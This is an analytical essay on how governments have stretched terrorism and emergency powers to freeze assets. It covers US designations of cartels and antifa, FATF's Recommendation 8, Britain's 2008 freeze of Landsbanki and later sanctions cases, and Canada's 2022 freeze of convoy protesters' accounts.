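On his first day back in office, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14157* (Federal Register, 2025), which began the process of designating cartels and gangs. He declared a new emergency over them, as IEEPA's purpose clause requires for a new threat, but the designations still used the test in the 2001 order, as amended. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the State Department found that the groups had committed terrorism that threatened the United States, posed a significant risk of committing it, or had trained for it.

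The government argued that these groups were no longer ordinary criminals because they used assassination and terror, acted almost as governments in parts of Mexico, and had links with terrorist organisations and hostile states. Critics answered that cartels want money rather than the political change terrorists seek. *When Crime Becomes Terror*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, treats political aims as the main difference between the two and calls the use of the terrorist label for cartels a significant change in American policy.

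The critics are right about the difference in motive, but the order's definition does not depend on it. A cartel that murders a mayor to stop police patrols is trying to influence a government by intimidation, even if its only aim is to sell drugs. The 2001 wording was broad enough that the government could apply it to cartels without stretching it very far, although few people at the time would have expected to find a cartel on a list of terrorists.

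The designations had little immediate effect on frozen money. The Congressional Research Service's *Designating Cartels and Other Criminal Organizations as Foreign Terrorists* (2025) shows that all but one of the eight groups were already subject to freezes under laws and orders on drugs or organised crime. The exception was Carteles Unidos, an alliance of Mexican criminal groups. This supports the experts quoted by American University (2025), who called the designations redundant.

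The designations did have other new effects. The State Department also put the groups on its separate list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations, which makes it a crime to knowingly give them "material support", punishable by up to life in prison if someone dies as a result. Foreign banks that handle their money now risk losing access to the United States, and members face additional immigration bars. Mexico's government had long objected that many people might count as supporters. A fruit packer who pays a cartel to leave its lorries alone, for example, is a victim of extortion but has also given the cartel money.

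### The memorandum on domestic political violence

The next extension concerned political violence at home. On 22 September 2025, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed an order calling antifa, a loose movement of self-described antifascists, a domestic terrorist organisation. Three days later he issued a memorandum known as NSPM-7. No American statute provides for a list of domestic terrorist organisations or for freezing a listed group's money, an objection raised in Just Security's *How the Domestic Terrorist Label Endangers Rights and Drives Extremist Violence*. Neither the order nor the memorandum created these powers.

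The White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025) directs agencies to use the powers they already have. The FBI-led terrorism task forces must investigate funders as well as attackers. The Treasury must trace the money and advise banks on filing suspicious activity reports, and the IRS must ensure that no tax-exempt body finances political violence "directly or indirectly". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was also running the IRS, said the Treasury and the IRS would use their investigative and financial tools, according to DLA Piper's *NSPM-7* (2025).

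The memorandum begins the government's case with acts of violence that nobody disputes: Kirk's murder, two attempts on Trump's life, the attempted murder of a Supreme Court justice, and a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas the day before the memorandum was issued. If someone is paying for such attacks, investigators should find out who. The memorandum also directs agencies to act within the law.

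The memorandum describes a much broader threat than these attacks. Federal law defines domestic terrorism as crimes dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence the government. The memorandum tells the attorney general to include trespass and civil disorder among the terrorism priorities, and it names anti-capitalism and "extremism on migration, race, and gender" as common threads in the violence. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Version of "Domestic Terrorism" vs. the First Amendment* (2026) argues that the administration has given itself permission to prosecute people for their political views. Prosecutors would still have to prove a crime, so the more immediate danger is investigation, because a bank can report a donor without proving anything and the donor will probably never know.

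The Bank Secrecy Act has covered intelligence work against domestic terrorism since 2021, so this use of bank reports did not need an amendment. The year before the new memorandum, Republicans had complained that the FBI and FinCEN were giving banks political search terms after the Capitol attack. The memorandum asks the Treasury for guidance on a different set of suspects. The law did not settle the earlier dispute and has not changed since.

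### Foreign groups and their American contacts

The administration could use its freezing power against foreign groups. On 13 November 2025 the State Department designated Antifa Ost in Germany, an Italian anarchist federation and two Greek groups. The Washington Examiner's *State Department designates antifa groups in Europe as foreign terrorist organizations* reported that the department linked them to violence including car bombings and targeted shootings. Such attacks easily fit the 2001 definition, and left-wing groups were never exempt from it, as the left-wing group 17 November has been on the list since that year.

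The designations of 26 August 2026 are harder to justify. JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026) confirms that they rested on the 2001 order. The US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* accuses the British group Palestine Action of breaking into military sites, causing millions of dollars in damage to equipment and supporting acts that injured police officers. Britain had already banned the group after members allegedly entered an air force base and sprayed red paint on two aircraft. The Treasury relied on a ground that covers support for "an act of terrorism" and that since 2019 has not required a threat to the United States.

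Damaging a military aircraft to change government policy arguably falls within the American definition of terrorism, because it is dangerous to property and may be meant to coerce. It would not meet the Council's 2004 definition unless the person also intended death, serious injury or hostage-taking. The UN human rights chief said the British ban raised "serious concerns" that the authorities were applying terrorism laws to conduct that was not terrorism. The ban was still in dispute when Washington relied on it, as Britain's Supreme Court had agreed to hear an appeal against a ruling that it was lawful (Psaledakis and Acharya, 2026).

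The second target was Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that provides encrypted email and web hosting to activists. The Treasury said the collective vetted users for their politics and served violent groups, including the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a designated terrorist organisation. The State Department added that the collective had shared information about targets with American antifa groups. If that is true, the collective did much more than provide internet services to some bad customers. But the Treasury's announcement did not identify a particular attack that the collective had helped with. The support ground also does not expressly require the supporter to know about the attack, although the order does require knowledge before the Treasury can punish a foreign bank.

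Terrorist designations can build on each other, as they did with Masar Badil, a pro-Palestinian network. The United States listed the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, an armed group, in 1997. In October 2024 it designated Samidoun, a prisoner support network, as a front for that group. In 2026 it designated Masar Badil for being controlled by Samidoun or acting for it, and two people for leading Masar Badil. Only the first designation required evidence of violence. If one of the later designations is wrong, everyone whose own designation depends on it may lose their money because of the error.

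The State Department defends the government's focus on the left by claiming that far-left attacks and plots in the United States now outnumber those of any other ideology (quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *State Department advances Trump crackdown on ‘far-left terrorism’*, 2026). A September 2025 CSIS analysis partly supports this claim. It found that left-wing attacks were on course to outnumber far-right ones for the first time in 30 years, but that they had risen from very low levels and were remarkably less lethal than right-wing or jihadist attacks. These figures justify paying attention to left-wing violence, but they are not evidence of whether a particular email provider committed terrorism.

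The Treasury says the United States does not sanction people for political speech, and none of the targets it named in August was based in America. Critics worry more about what could follow. Patel (2026), in *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists*, warns that false claims of foreign ties could let the government use tools meant for groups such as Islamic State against its opponents at home.

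The amended order makes this possible without a domestic terrorism list. If a protest group in Oregon paid a designated foreign collective €200 a year to host its website, the payment would probably break American sanctions. The Treasury can impose a civil penalty even if the group did not know about the designation. It could also decide that the payment was material support and designate the group itself, which would freeze all its money. The group could argue that IEEPA's exceptions for communications and information protect its use of the site, but its bank account would be frozen while it did so. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) warned American charities about such risks after the first antifa designations.

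Some states have begun to write their own rules for designating terrorist organisations. *How The War on Terror Continues To Terrorize Communities 25 Years Later*, published by In These Times, reports that a Florida law in force since July 2026 lets state officials designate domestic terrorist organisations, a power Congress has never given the President.

### Critics' bank accounts in four other places

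Governments elsewhere have already used terrorism laws, or freezes modelled on them, against journalists, protesters and opposition politicians.

In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering agency asked banks for the transactions of 20 people and 37 organisations, including investigative journalists and human rights groups. The law allowed such requests when the agency suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. The government called the request routine, but UN human rights experts said Serbia was misusing its terrorism laws to intimidate civil society. Serbia did not freeze the accounts, but it obtained information about who paid its critics.

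In October 2020, large crowds in Nigeria protested against a police unit notorious for abuse. The central bank then told a federal court that it suspected terrorist financing, and in November the court froze the accounts of 20 people and companies linked to the protests. The judge made the order after hearing only from the central bank. One target, the public affairs firm Gatefield, had been paying journalists to cover the demonstrations. The court lifted the freeze in February 2021 after the two sides agreed to end the case, so the central bank never had to prove its suspicion.

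Russia's financial monitoring agency keeps a joint list of terrorists and extremists, so the authorities have less need to stretch the word "terrorist". Russian courts have labelled peaceful organisations extremist, including the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation. The agency can list people once investigators accuse them, before any trial, and banks must then block their accounts except for a small allowance. It added Navalny in January 2022 and the "international LGBT movement" in 2024.

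Hong Kong officials drew on existing terrorism law to write the freezing rules for the national security law of 2020. The security secretary can freeze property reasonably suspected of being connected to a national security offence. In June 2021 the secretary froze HK$18 million belonging to companies behind *Apple Daily*, a newspaper critical of the government. The freeze helped to close the paper a week later, when it could not pay its staff. Officials said they were targeting collusion with foreign forces, not journalism. A court convicted the paper's founder, Jimmy Lai, in December 2025, more than four years after the freeze.

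In Serbia and Nigeria, the law still required a suspicion of serious crime, but officials did not have to show good evidence for that suspicion to anyone who could object. An early hearing with both sides present would have helped more there than a better definition of terrorism. In Russia and Hong Kong, the offences were broad enough to cover political opposition, so a court that applied the law faithfully could still approve the freeze.

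### Recommendation 8

International standards gave governments another reason to watch charities. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and evaluates how well countries follow them. Few finance ministers are willing to ignore the FATF, even though it cannot pass laws, because it can put a country on its "grey list", which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with that country.

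In October 2001 the FATF adopted the standard that became Recommendation 8. In it, the FATF described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and told countries to review their laws. The concern had some basis, since armed groups had used charities to raise and move money. But the wording made no distinction between the risk from a village football club and the risk from a relief agency in a war zone. Governments that already disliked independent groups could present new restrictions on them as an international obligation.

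In December 2020, Turkey passed a law against financing weapons of mass destruction, but many of its provisions concerned associations. It allowed the interior minister to suspend an association's officers if prosecutors had charged them with terrorism offences. Turkish prosecutors brought such charges against many journalists, lawyers and activists. The government said it was meeting FATF requirements after a critical evaluation.

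By then the FATF had already narrowed the recommendation. In 2016 it removed the words "particularly vulnerable" and told countries to concentrate on the organisations actually at risk. In 2021 it began studying the unintended consequences of its own standards, and that October it published a stocktake identifying four problems: banks refusing whole classes of customer, people losing access to financial services, undue targeting of non-profits, and damage to human rights. The FATF said much of the harm to non-profits arose because countries had not followed the risk-based approach.

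In November 2023 the FATF revised Recommendation 8 again. Countries must now identify the non-profits that fall within the FATF's definition, assess their risks and apply "focused, proportionate and risk-based" measures. These measures should not unduly disrupt or discourage legitimate charity work. The FATF also changed how it evaluates countries, so that excessive regulation can count against them.

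### Did narrowing the standard change conduct?

The 2016 revision of Recommendation 8 did little to stop governments that wanted to control their critics. The Serbian request, the Nigerian freeze and the Turkish law all came four years later. Countries can pass laws in response to a recommendation, but narrowing the recommendation does not repeal those laws. Several of the worst uses had little to do with Recommendation 8. Russia and Hong Kong relied on domestic security law, and Nigeria's central bank went to court over protesters, most of whom did not run charities.

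The 2023 revision may prove stronger because evaluators can lower a country's rating for imposing excessive controls on non-profits. In 2024 the FATF had already found India only partially compliant with Recommendation 8 and wanted its controls on non-profits to follow risk more closely. However, evaluations under the new method take years to reach every country, and a poor mark on one of the 40 recommendations will not by itself put a country on the grey list. The revision gives charities a useful argument in countries that care about their ratings, but it is unlikely to deter a government that wants to silence a newspaper.

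The United States, a founding member of the FATF, provides some early evidence. Two years after the revision called for focused measures, the White House told the IRS in the memorandum to ensure that no tax-exempt organisation was even indirectly financing political violence, but did not ask for an assessment of which organisations were at risk.

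## Britain's freeze of an Icelandic bank under an anti-terrorism act

On 8 October 2008, during the financial crisis, the British Treasury froze the funds of Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank, under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. Nobody suspected the bank of financing terrorism. The part of the act that the Treasury used does not mention terrorism, so the Treasury did not have to stretch the word's meaning.

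### The two grounds in section 4

Parliament passed the act in December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. Part 2 of UK Parliament's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* (2001) deals with freezing orders. Under section 4, the Treasury may make one if it reasonably believes that someone has taken, or is likely to take, either of two kinds of action:

- action "to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy (or part of it)"
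- action that threatens the life or property of British nationals or residents

The person responsible must be a foreign government or a resident of another country. But an order may also cover anyone the Treasury reasonably believes is helping that government or person, even if the helper lives in Britain.

The two grounds are alternatives, so harm to one part of the economy is enough, even if the foreigner has broken no law and threatened nobody. The economic ground is also easier to use, because the Treasury can act on it without consulting anyone, whereas it must consult another minister before acting on a threat to life or property.

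Most of the limits on the Treasury's power are procedural. An order takes effect at once but lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and long recesses do not count towards the 28 days. An approved order expires after two years, and the Treasury must keep it under review until then. The Treasury can make a new order when the old one ends.

According to the official explanatory notes to Part 2, the economic ground came from a 1964 law on emergency powers, which Part 2 replaced. The ground covering threats to life or property was new. Parliament had therefore added a power suited to terrorism to an existing economic one, and put both in an act that most people knew by the first word of its title, "Anti-terrorism".

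### What ministers told Parliament in 2001

The act's full title was more accurate, listing "the freezing of assets" separately from terrorism and security. Lord Rooker, the minister who opened the main debate in the House of Lords, wrongly said that Parts 1 and 2 "are specific to terrorism", according to the official record, Hansard's *HL Deb 27 November 2001 vol 629 cc142-62* (2001). Moments later he correctly said that Part 2 would apply "wherever there is an overseas threat to the UK economy".

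The Lords examined the difference the next day, as Hansard's *HL Deb 28 November 2001 vol 629 cc329-69* (2001) shows. Lord Goodhart, a Liberal Democrat, proposed limiting the economic ground to action "involving terrorism". He imagined a Japanese carmaker choosing between Britain and Switzerland for a new factory. If the Swiss government won the factory by offering a tax holiday, that would harm the British economy, and the Treasury could in theory freeze the Swiss government's funds. Goodhart pointed out that the 1964 law had used the same words for the much narrower purpose of blocking payments that a foreign government had ordered someone to make.

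Lord McIntosh, for the government, refused the change. He said the power also had to cover wars and civil unrest, and that ministers had used the 1964 law for sanctions on Iraq and Serbia. He also argued that the Treasury might be unable to prove a link to terrorism when it had to act. That argument was weak because Goodhart's wording would have required only a reasonable belief.

McIntosh did not deny that the clause covered the Swiss example. He pointed instead to outside restraints, including European law, world trade rules and the European Convention on Human Rights. He also assured the Lords that the government would use freezing orders "only in emergencies and in defence of national security". Goodhart remained dissatisfied but withdrew his amendment, accepting that the government had never meant to limit the clause to terrorism.

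Lord Kingsland, a Conservative, had suggested limiting the economic ground to action that was unlawful or intended to cause harm. McIntosh called this unnecessary. The Treasury might well have met that test in 2008, since it accused Iceland of breaking European rules, but the test would have given a court a definite legal question to decide.

The Lords therefore knew how broad the power was before they approved it. McIntosh's assurance about national security had little legal force, because British courts generally consult ministers' statements only when a statute's wording is unclear, and this wording was clear.

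### A warning that ministers did not follow

Parliament appointed no permanent reviewer for Part 2, but the act required one general review. The Privy Counsellor Review Committee, nine senior figures led by Lord Newton, published its *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Review* in 2003. The committee found that the Treasury had not yet used Part 2. It called the circumstances for a freeze "broad" and noted that the act provided no appeal. It thought the safeguards might be adequate in wartime but were untested in other circumstances.

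The committee wanted Parliament to write a separate law for terrorist freezes, reconsider the other emergencies in a bill on civil emergencies, and then let Part 2 lapse. It also used a power to make the whole act expire after six months unless both Houses debated its report. Both did, so the act survived. In April 2004 a peer asked why ministers had rejected most of the recommendations before Parliament debated them (Hansard's *HL Deb 21 April 2004 vol 660 c42WA* (2004)). The government replied that it had considered them carefully, and Part 2 stayed as it was.

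### The freeze of 8 October 2008

Landsbanki had attracted about 300,000 British savers to Icesave, an online savings business run through its British branch. Iceland's three large banks had borrowed far more than the country could cover, and lenders stopped refinancing them after the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September. On 7 October, Iceland's financial regulator took control of Landsbanki and put it into receivership. The Icelandic government guaranteed deposits at branches in Iceland but not at branches abroad.

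The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, telephoned Iceland's finance minister that day. The next morning he said on the radio that Iceland did not intend to honour its obligations in Britain. A transcript published later shows that the Icelandic minister neither promised nor flatly refused to cover British savers.

The Treasury made its order at 10.00 that morning, brought it into force at 10.10 and laid it before Parliament at noon. *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (HM Treasury, 2008) named the bank, its receivers, Iceland's central bank, its financial regulator and the Government of Iceland. It froze only Landsbanki's own funds and any funds relating to Landsbanki that the Icelandic authorities held, so Iceland's other public money was not frozen. Anyone who moved the frozen funds without permission risked up to two years in prison.

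The order let the Treasury license payments, with or without conditions, which mattered because a bank that cannot do any business quickly loses value. Five days later Darling announced that the Bank of England was lending Landsbanki up to £100 million against security. According to the Merits of Statutory Instruments Committee's *Twenty-Ninth Report* (2008), the loan was meant to help maximise what British creditors recovered. Both the freeze and the loan were meant to keep the assets in Britain and sell them for a good price.

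The same committee, which checks regulations for the House of Lords, drew the order to the House's attention and remarked in a footnote that Part 2 "contains no explicit reference to terrorism". HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Landsbanki Freezing (Amendment) Order 2008* (2008) also described Part 2 as general emergency powers not limited to terrorism.

That memorandum accompanied corrections on 20 October, most of them minor, but one repaired an omission. The act allows the Treasury to name only people it reasonably believes have caused or threatened the harm, or have helped those who did. HM Treasury's *The Landsbanki Freezing (Amendment) Order 2008* (2008) added a statement that the Treasury believed this of those it had named. The Treasury was now formally accusing Iceland's government and central bank of harming the British economy, or being likely to. Both Houses approved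 the order after debates that the Treasury had scheduled for 27 and 28 October, about a week before the deadline.

The Treasury lifted the freeze in June 2009, just over eight months after imposing it and shortly after Iceland agreed terms for repaying Britain and the Netherlands, which had compensated their own savers. Landsbanki (2009) welcomed the decision as a step towards selling its assets at the best price for all creditors. By the time Icelandic voters rejected revised repayment terms in two referendums, Britain could no longer use the freeze as leverage.

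### Was the Treasury right about the harm?

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) justified the freeze by accusing Iceland of using Landsbanki's assets "to protect only Icelandic savers". This would have severely harmed British creditors, including many ordinary depositors. The Treasury also said that excluding foreign depositors was discriminatory and unlawful under the rules of the European Economic Area (EEA), which links Iceland to the EU's single market.

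The fear that assets would leave Britain was reasonable, because receivers in Reykjavik could have moved them within hours. Households, charities and local councils all had money in Icelandic banks. The day before the freeze, the Treasury had used a new banking law to rescue depositors at Heritable, a British company that Landsbanki owned. That law covered British companies, but Icesave was a branch of Landsbanki itself, which was Icelandic, so the 2001 act was the quickest tool available.

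In January 2013 the EFTA Court, which hears EEA cases involving Iceland, dismissed claims that Iceland had broken the deposit-guarantee rules and discriminated against foreign savers. The case was narrower than the Treasury's complaint against Iceland, and the ruling came more than four years after the freeze. By early 2016 Landsbanki's estate had repaid its depositors' claims in full, including those the British authorities had taken over.

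The Treasury's impact assessment gave the policy objective as "To avoid detriment to the UK economy", which merely repeated the statute. A minister who can state the objective in such general terms has to give almost no explanation for a freeze.

### Why Iceland did not sue

Iceland's prime minister, Geir Haarde, called the freeze "a completely unfriendly act". Iceland was a NATO ally, and Icelanders particularly resented Britain's use of an anti-terrorism law. In letters to British MPs the following April, the Government of Iceland (2009) was still objecting to it.

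Iceland hired the law firm Lovells to advise on whether it could overturn the order. The full opinion is confidential, but the Prime Minister's Office announced a published summary in *Lovells UK Legal Office Advice to the Government of Iceland*. In January 2009 the government decided not to sue over the Landsbanki order, apparently because it expected to lose. It chose to support a challenge by Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, to Britain's transfer of deposits from Kaupthing's British subsidiary. The High Court rejected that challenge in October 2009.

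A legal challenge would have been difficult because section 4 did not require any connection to terrorism, so Iceland could not win by showing that Landsbanki had none. It would have had to persuade a judge that the Treasury had no reasonable grounds to expect economic harm, or that the freeze was disproportionate. Few judges would have agreed in the middle of a banking collapse, when Iceland had guaranteed deposits only at branches in Iceland.

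The Treasury therefore obeyed the limit Parliament had written. The people who felt deceived had relied on the act's title and on McIntosh's assurance about national security, but a court would not have enforced either against the clear words of section 4.

### The harm done by the name

The order lawfully froze one bank's funds, but the association with terrorism affected the whole country. For a time, the Treasury's website listed Landsbanki as a sanctions target alongside al-Qaida and the Taliban. More than 80,000 people, in a country of about 320,000, signed a petition protesting that Icelanders were not terrorists. Icelandic companies reported that foreign banks were refusing their payments.

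It is hard to say how much of this damage came from the law's name, because Iceland's banks were collapsing anyway and foreign banks had good reason to avoid sending money through them. The UK Parliament Treasury Committee's *Report on Icelandic banks* (2009) found that Darling's remarks about Iceland's intentions also had a serious impact. The order raised enough legal questions that FMLC, a committee of financial lawyers, examined it separately in *Legal assessment of the impact on the financial markets* (2009).

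Still, the act's name added a needless risk. A compliance officer in Frankfurt who saw an Icelandic bank listed under an anti-terrorism act would probably stop its payments before reading section 4. The same power in a law on financial emergencies, as the Newton committee had wanted, would have kept the same money in Britain with less harm to people who had no connection with the bank.

The UK Parliament has not repealed section 4. In November 2008 it weakened one safeguard, so the Treasury no longer has to give someone whose assets it freezes any reasons that it could withhold in a court challenge (Better Regulation, *Qualification of duty to give reasons*, 2008). In 2016 the Treasury used Part 2 against Andrei Lugovoi and Dmitri Kovtun, whom a public inquiry had found responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian agent, in London. This time it relied on the threat to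 life. When the order expired after two years, the Treasury made another.

### Ahmed and the freezes Parliament had not approved

The Newton committee had recommended putting terrorist asset freezes into an act of Parliament. At the time, the Treasury imposed them through orders under the United Nations Act 1946, which lets the government do what is "necessary or expedient" to carry out certain Security Council decisions. Parliament did not have to approve the orders.

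In *Ahmed v HM Treasury*, decided in January 2010, several men challenged freezes under two such orders from 2006. One let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The other automatically froze the assets of anyone on the UN's list, leaving them no effective way to contest their listing in court. The men and their families needed licences even for ordinary living expenses.

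The Supreme Court quashed the Treasury's first order and the relevant part of the second. The first went further than UN Resolution 1373, which did not require states to freeze money on mere suspicion. The judges held that general words such as "expedient" did not authorise ministers to interfere so severely with basic rights. If Parliament wanted that result, it had to say so clearly and accept the political consequences.

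On 4 February the court refused the Treasury's request to delay the effect of its ruling. Six days later a temporary act restored the terrorism order, with retrospective effect, until the end of the year, so the men's assets stayed frozen even though they had clearly won their case.

The permanent act of December 2010 did improve their position. According to Hansard's *Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Bill [HL] Debate* (2010), the government accepted that a full freeze should require reasonable belief and that suspicion should be enough only for an interim one. Both also had to be necessary to protect the public from terrorism. People could appeal to the High Court, and an independent reviewer reported on the powers. Counsel's *Improving asset freezing* reported that the first reviewer, David Anderson, called the powers "remarkable" but thought the act better than earlier laws. By then the Treasury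 had designated 34 people and eight groups under it. The frozen assets totalled only about £100,000, because most of the targets were in prison or abroad.

Unlike section 4, the 1946 act tied its power to Security Council resolutions, which the minister did not control. A judge could therefore compare the Treasury's order with the resolution and see that the order went too far. The ruling did not keep the men's money free for long, but it forced ministers to ask Parliament for the power, and members demanded a stricter test.

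### Stated purposes under the 2018 act

Britain now imposes most of its sanctions under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, which Parliament passed to replace EU sanctions after Brexit. Regulations under it have also replaced the 2010 act's terrorist freezes. When ministers impose sanctions for reasons other than an international obligation, the regulations must state their purpose. Parliament listed the permitted purposes, which include preventing terrorism, protecting national security, deterring serious human rights abuses and furthering "a foreign policy objective" of the government.

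That last item covers almost anything a government wants from another country. Ministers could probably have frozen Landsbanki's funds under this act, without needing to mention terrorism, by writing regulations to make Iceland treat British savers equally. But the regulations would have had to state that aim, and a court could then have asked whether each freeze served it.

Ministers can also change their stated purpose. The original aim of the Russia regulations of 2019 was to make Russia stop destabilising Ukraine. In 2023 ministers added the aim of getting Russia to pay compensation for the war, so the sanctions could lawfully continue after the fighting ended. They made the change publicly, in a document that Parliament could reject.

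Courts have interpreted the stated purposes broadly. In January 2024 the High Court upheld the freeze on the assets of Graham Phillips, a British video blogger who had published pro-Russian material from occupied Ukraine. The judge accepted that restricting him served the aim of protecting Ukraine, despite the effect on his freedom of expression.

In July 2025, the Supreme Court considered the Russia regulations in two appeals that it heard together. REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Rules on Sanctions Proportionality* (2025) describes the first appellant, Eugene Shvidler, as a British citizen and long-time associate of the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich. The government had frozen his assets in March 2022 because of that association and because he had been a director of Evraz, a mining and steel company with large operations in Russia. The second appellant, Dalston Projects, owned a yacht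 that the government had detained in London. The yacht's ultimate owner was a Russian businessman, but the government did not argue in court that he had ties to President Putin.

Both argued that the measures interfered disproportionately with their rights. To be proportionate, a measure must, among other things, have a rational connection with its aim. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler (Appellant) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) describes the aim here as pressing Russia to end the war. The government argued that freezing Shvidler's assets would encourage him and other wealthy people with Russian connections to distance themselves from the regime or speak against it.

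The majority accepted the argument and dismissed both appeals. It did not require evidence that either measure would have an effect alone, because sanctions work through their combined pressure. Zybutz (2025) explains in *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* that judges must assess proportionality themselves but give ministers wide discretion over how to respond to Russia.

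Lord Leggatt was the only dissenter (The Global Legal Post, *UK Supreme Court upholds Russia sanctions in landmark ruling*). He agreed with the majority about the yacht but considered the freeze on Shvidler unjust (Wiss-Carline, 2026, *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*). Shvidler had done nothing unlawful, and the freeze had no end date. Leggatt doubted it would put real pressure on the Russian government.

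*Dinsdale Piranha, the Supreme Court*, in Financial Regulation International, was harsher, saying that the court had become "a rubber stamp for civil servants and ministers". That goes too far, since a court that weighs proportionality for itself could still stop a freeze that had nothing to do with Russia. But when the stated purpose is to put pressure on a foreign government, ministers can connect it to almost any wealthy person with ties to that country. Shvidler could not free his money by changing his own conduct, because the purpose depended on what Russia did.

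## Canada's freeze of protesters' bank accounts in 2022

In February 2022 the Canadian government ordered financial firms to freeze the money of people taking part in blockades against COVID-19 rules. It acted under the Emergencies Act of 1988, which no government had used before. The Act sets a much stricter test than the British law, which was broad enough to make freezing Landsbanki's funds lawful. Two courts have held that the Canadian government did not meet that test, the first almost two years after the freeze ended.

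### A test borrowed from the intelligence service

The act replaced the War Measures Act, which governments had used to intern people in both world wars and to suspend civil liberties during a kidnapping crisis in Quebec in 1970. Under the Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988), the cabinet can declare a public order emergency if it believes, "on reasonable grounds", that the situation requires special temporary measures and meets three conditions:

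- It arises from "threats to the security of Canada".
- It seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety on a scale that a province cannot handle, or it seriously threatens the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territory.
- No other Canadian law can deal with it effectively.

An early version of the bill that became the Emergencies Act required only that the cabinet be "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. The final version required "reasonable grounds", and the Federal Court later treated that change as a sign that Parliament expected judges to review the decision. American courts, by contrast, have generally deferred to the President's finding of an emergency under IEEPA.

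Parliament took the meaning of "threats to the security of Canada" from the *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (1984), which governs the intelligence agency CSIS. That definition covers espionage and sabotage, some foreign-influenced activity, attempts to overthrow the system of government, and activity supporting "serious violence against persons or property" for a political, religious or ideological objective. It excludes lawful protest unless people combine it with one of these activities.

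CSIS uses this definition to decide what to investigate. One speaker in the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca said the wording was intentionally broad because the agency has to examine potential threats that are "not quite there yet", but had difficulty with broadening the part on political violence any further. The Emergencies Act uses the same words for a much more drastic decision, so its other two conditions matter.

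A declaration expires after 30 days unless the cabinet renews it, and every order made under it ends at the same time. The cabinet can also limit the declaration to part of the country. Section 19 of Canada's *Emergencies Act* lists the permitted measures. These include regulating or prohibiting "the use of specified property", which allowed the government to freeze people's money. Like the original IEEPA, section 19 does not permit forfeiture, which the act allows only in more serious kinds of emergency.

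### From the convoy to the proclamation

Protesters in hundreds of vehicles reached Ottawa on 28 January 2022 to oppose vaccination requirements for cross-border truckers and other pandemic rules. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) describes blaring horns, exhaust fumes, and reports of harassment and assault. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including Canada's busiest, the Ambassador Bridge. At Coutts in Alberta, police seized 14 firearms and charged four men with conspiracy to murder, but none of them was convicted of that offence.

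The proclamation of 14 February gave five reasons for declaring an emergency. Only the first closely followed the CSIS definition, by linking the blockades to activities that supported serious violence. The others were harm to the economy, harm to trade relations, shortages of essential goods, and the potential for more unrest and violence.

CSIS never assessed the protests as a threat to the security of Canada under its own act. But its director, David Vigneault, told the later public inquiry that he had advised Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to use the Emergencies Act after learning that government lawyers thought the definition of such a threat could be read more broadly under that act. The government refused to publish the lawyers' opinion, so the public could not read its reasoning for reinterpreting the limit.

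### Designated persons whom nobody designated

The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), which took effect on 15 February, applied to "designated persons", meaning anyone engaged, "directly or indirectly", in an activity that separate emergency regulations had prohibited. Those activities included joining an assembly likely to breach the peace by seriously disrupting traffic or trade, travelling to one, and providing property to help someone take part. A freeze usually begins when an official names someone, but the Order did not name anyone or provide a way to do so.

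The order then worked as follows:

1. Banks, credit unions, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and crowdfunding platforms had to stop dealing with a designated person's property and stop providing financial services to that person. Existing insurance policies stayed in force, except on vehicles used in the protests.
2. Each firm had to determine "on a continuing basis" whether it held such property.
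3. Federal and provincial bodies could give firms any information that would help to apply the order.
4. Firms had to report the property, and any transactions involving it, to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or CSIS without delay.

The freeze required no court order. It also covered joint accounts, so it could leave a protester's spouse without money. The government argued that exempting joint accounts would have made the freeze easy to evade.

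In practice, the RCMP supplied names to financial firms. Some were suspects in criminal investigations by the Ottawa and Ontario police, and those forces did not contact the suspects first. Other names came from information about vehicles parked in central Ottawa. The RCMP said it never gave banks a list of donors. When firms asked how to find designated persons themselves, the RCMP told them to "leverage the news" and search the internet and social media.

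Suppose a retired teacher walked to Parliament Hill on 16 February and gave a flask of coffee to a peaceful protester standing near the trucks. She would have been a designated person, because she had provided property to benefit someone in a prohibited assembly. The law would have required her bank to freeze all her accounts, although the bank had no way of knowing about the coffee. If the bank saw a photograph of her online, it would have had to decide without any guidance whether the photograph gave it "reason to believe" she was a designated person, and if so, report her to the police.

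The order barred lawsuits against a firm "for complying", while anyone who disobeyed risked a fine or up to five years in prison. The order does not explicitly cover a bank that freezes the wrong person's account, but Department of Justice Canada's *Emergencies Act Measures* describes the aim as protecting firms that act in good faith. A cautious bank therefore had good reason to freeze an account when in doubt.

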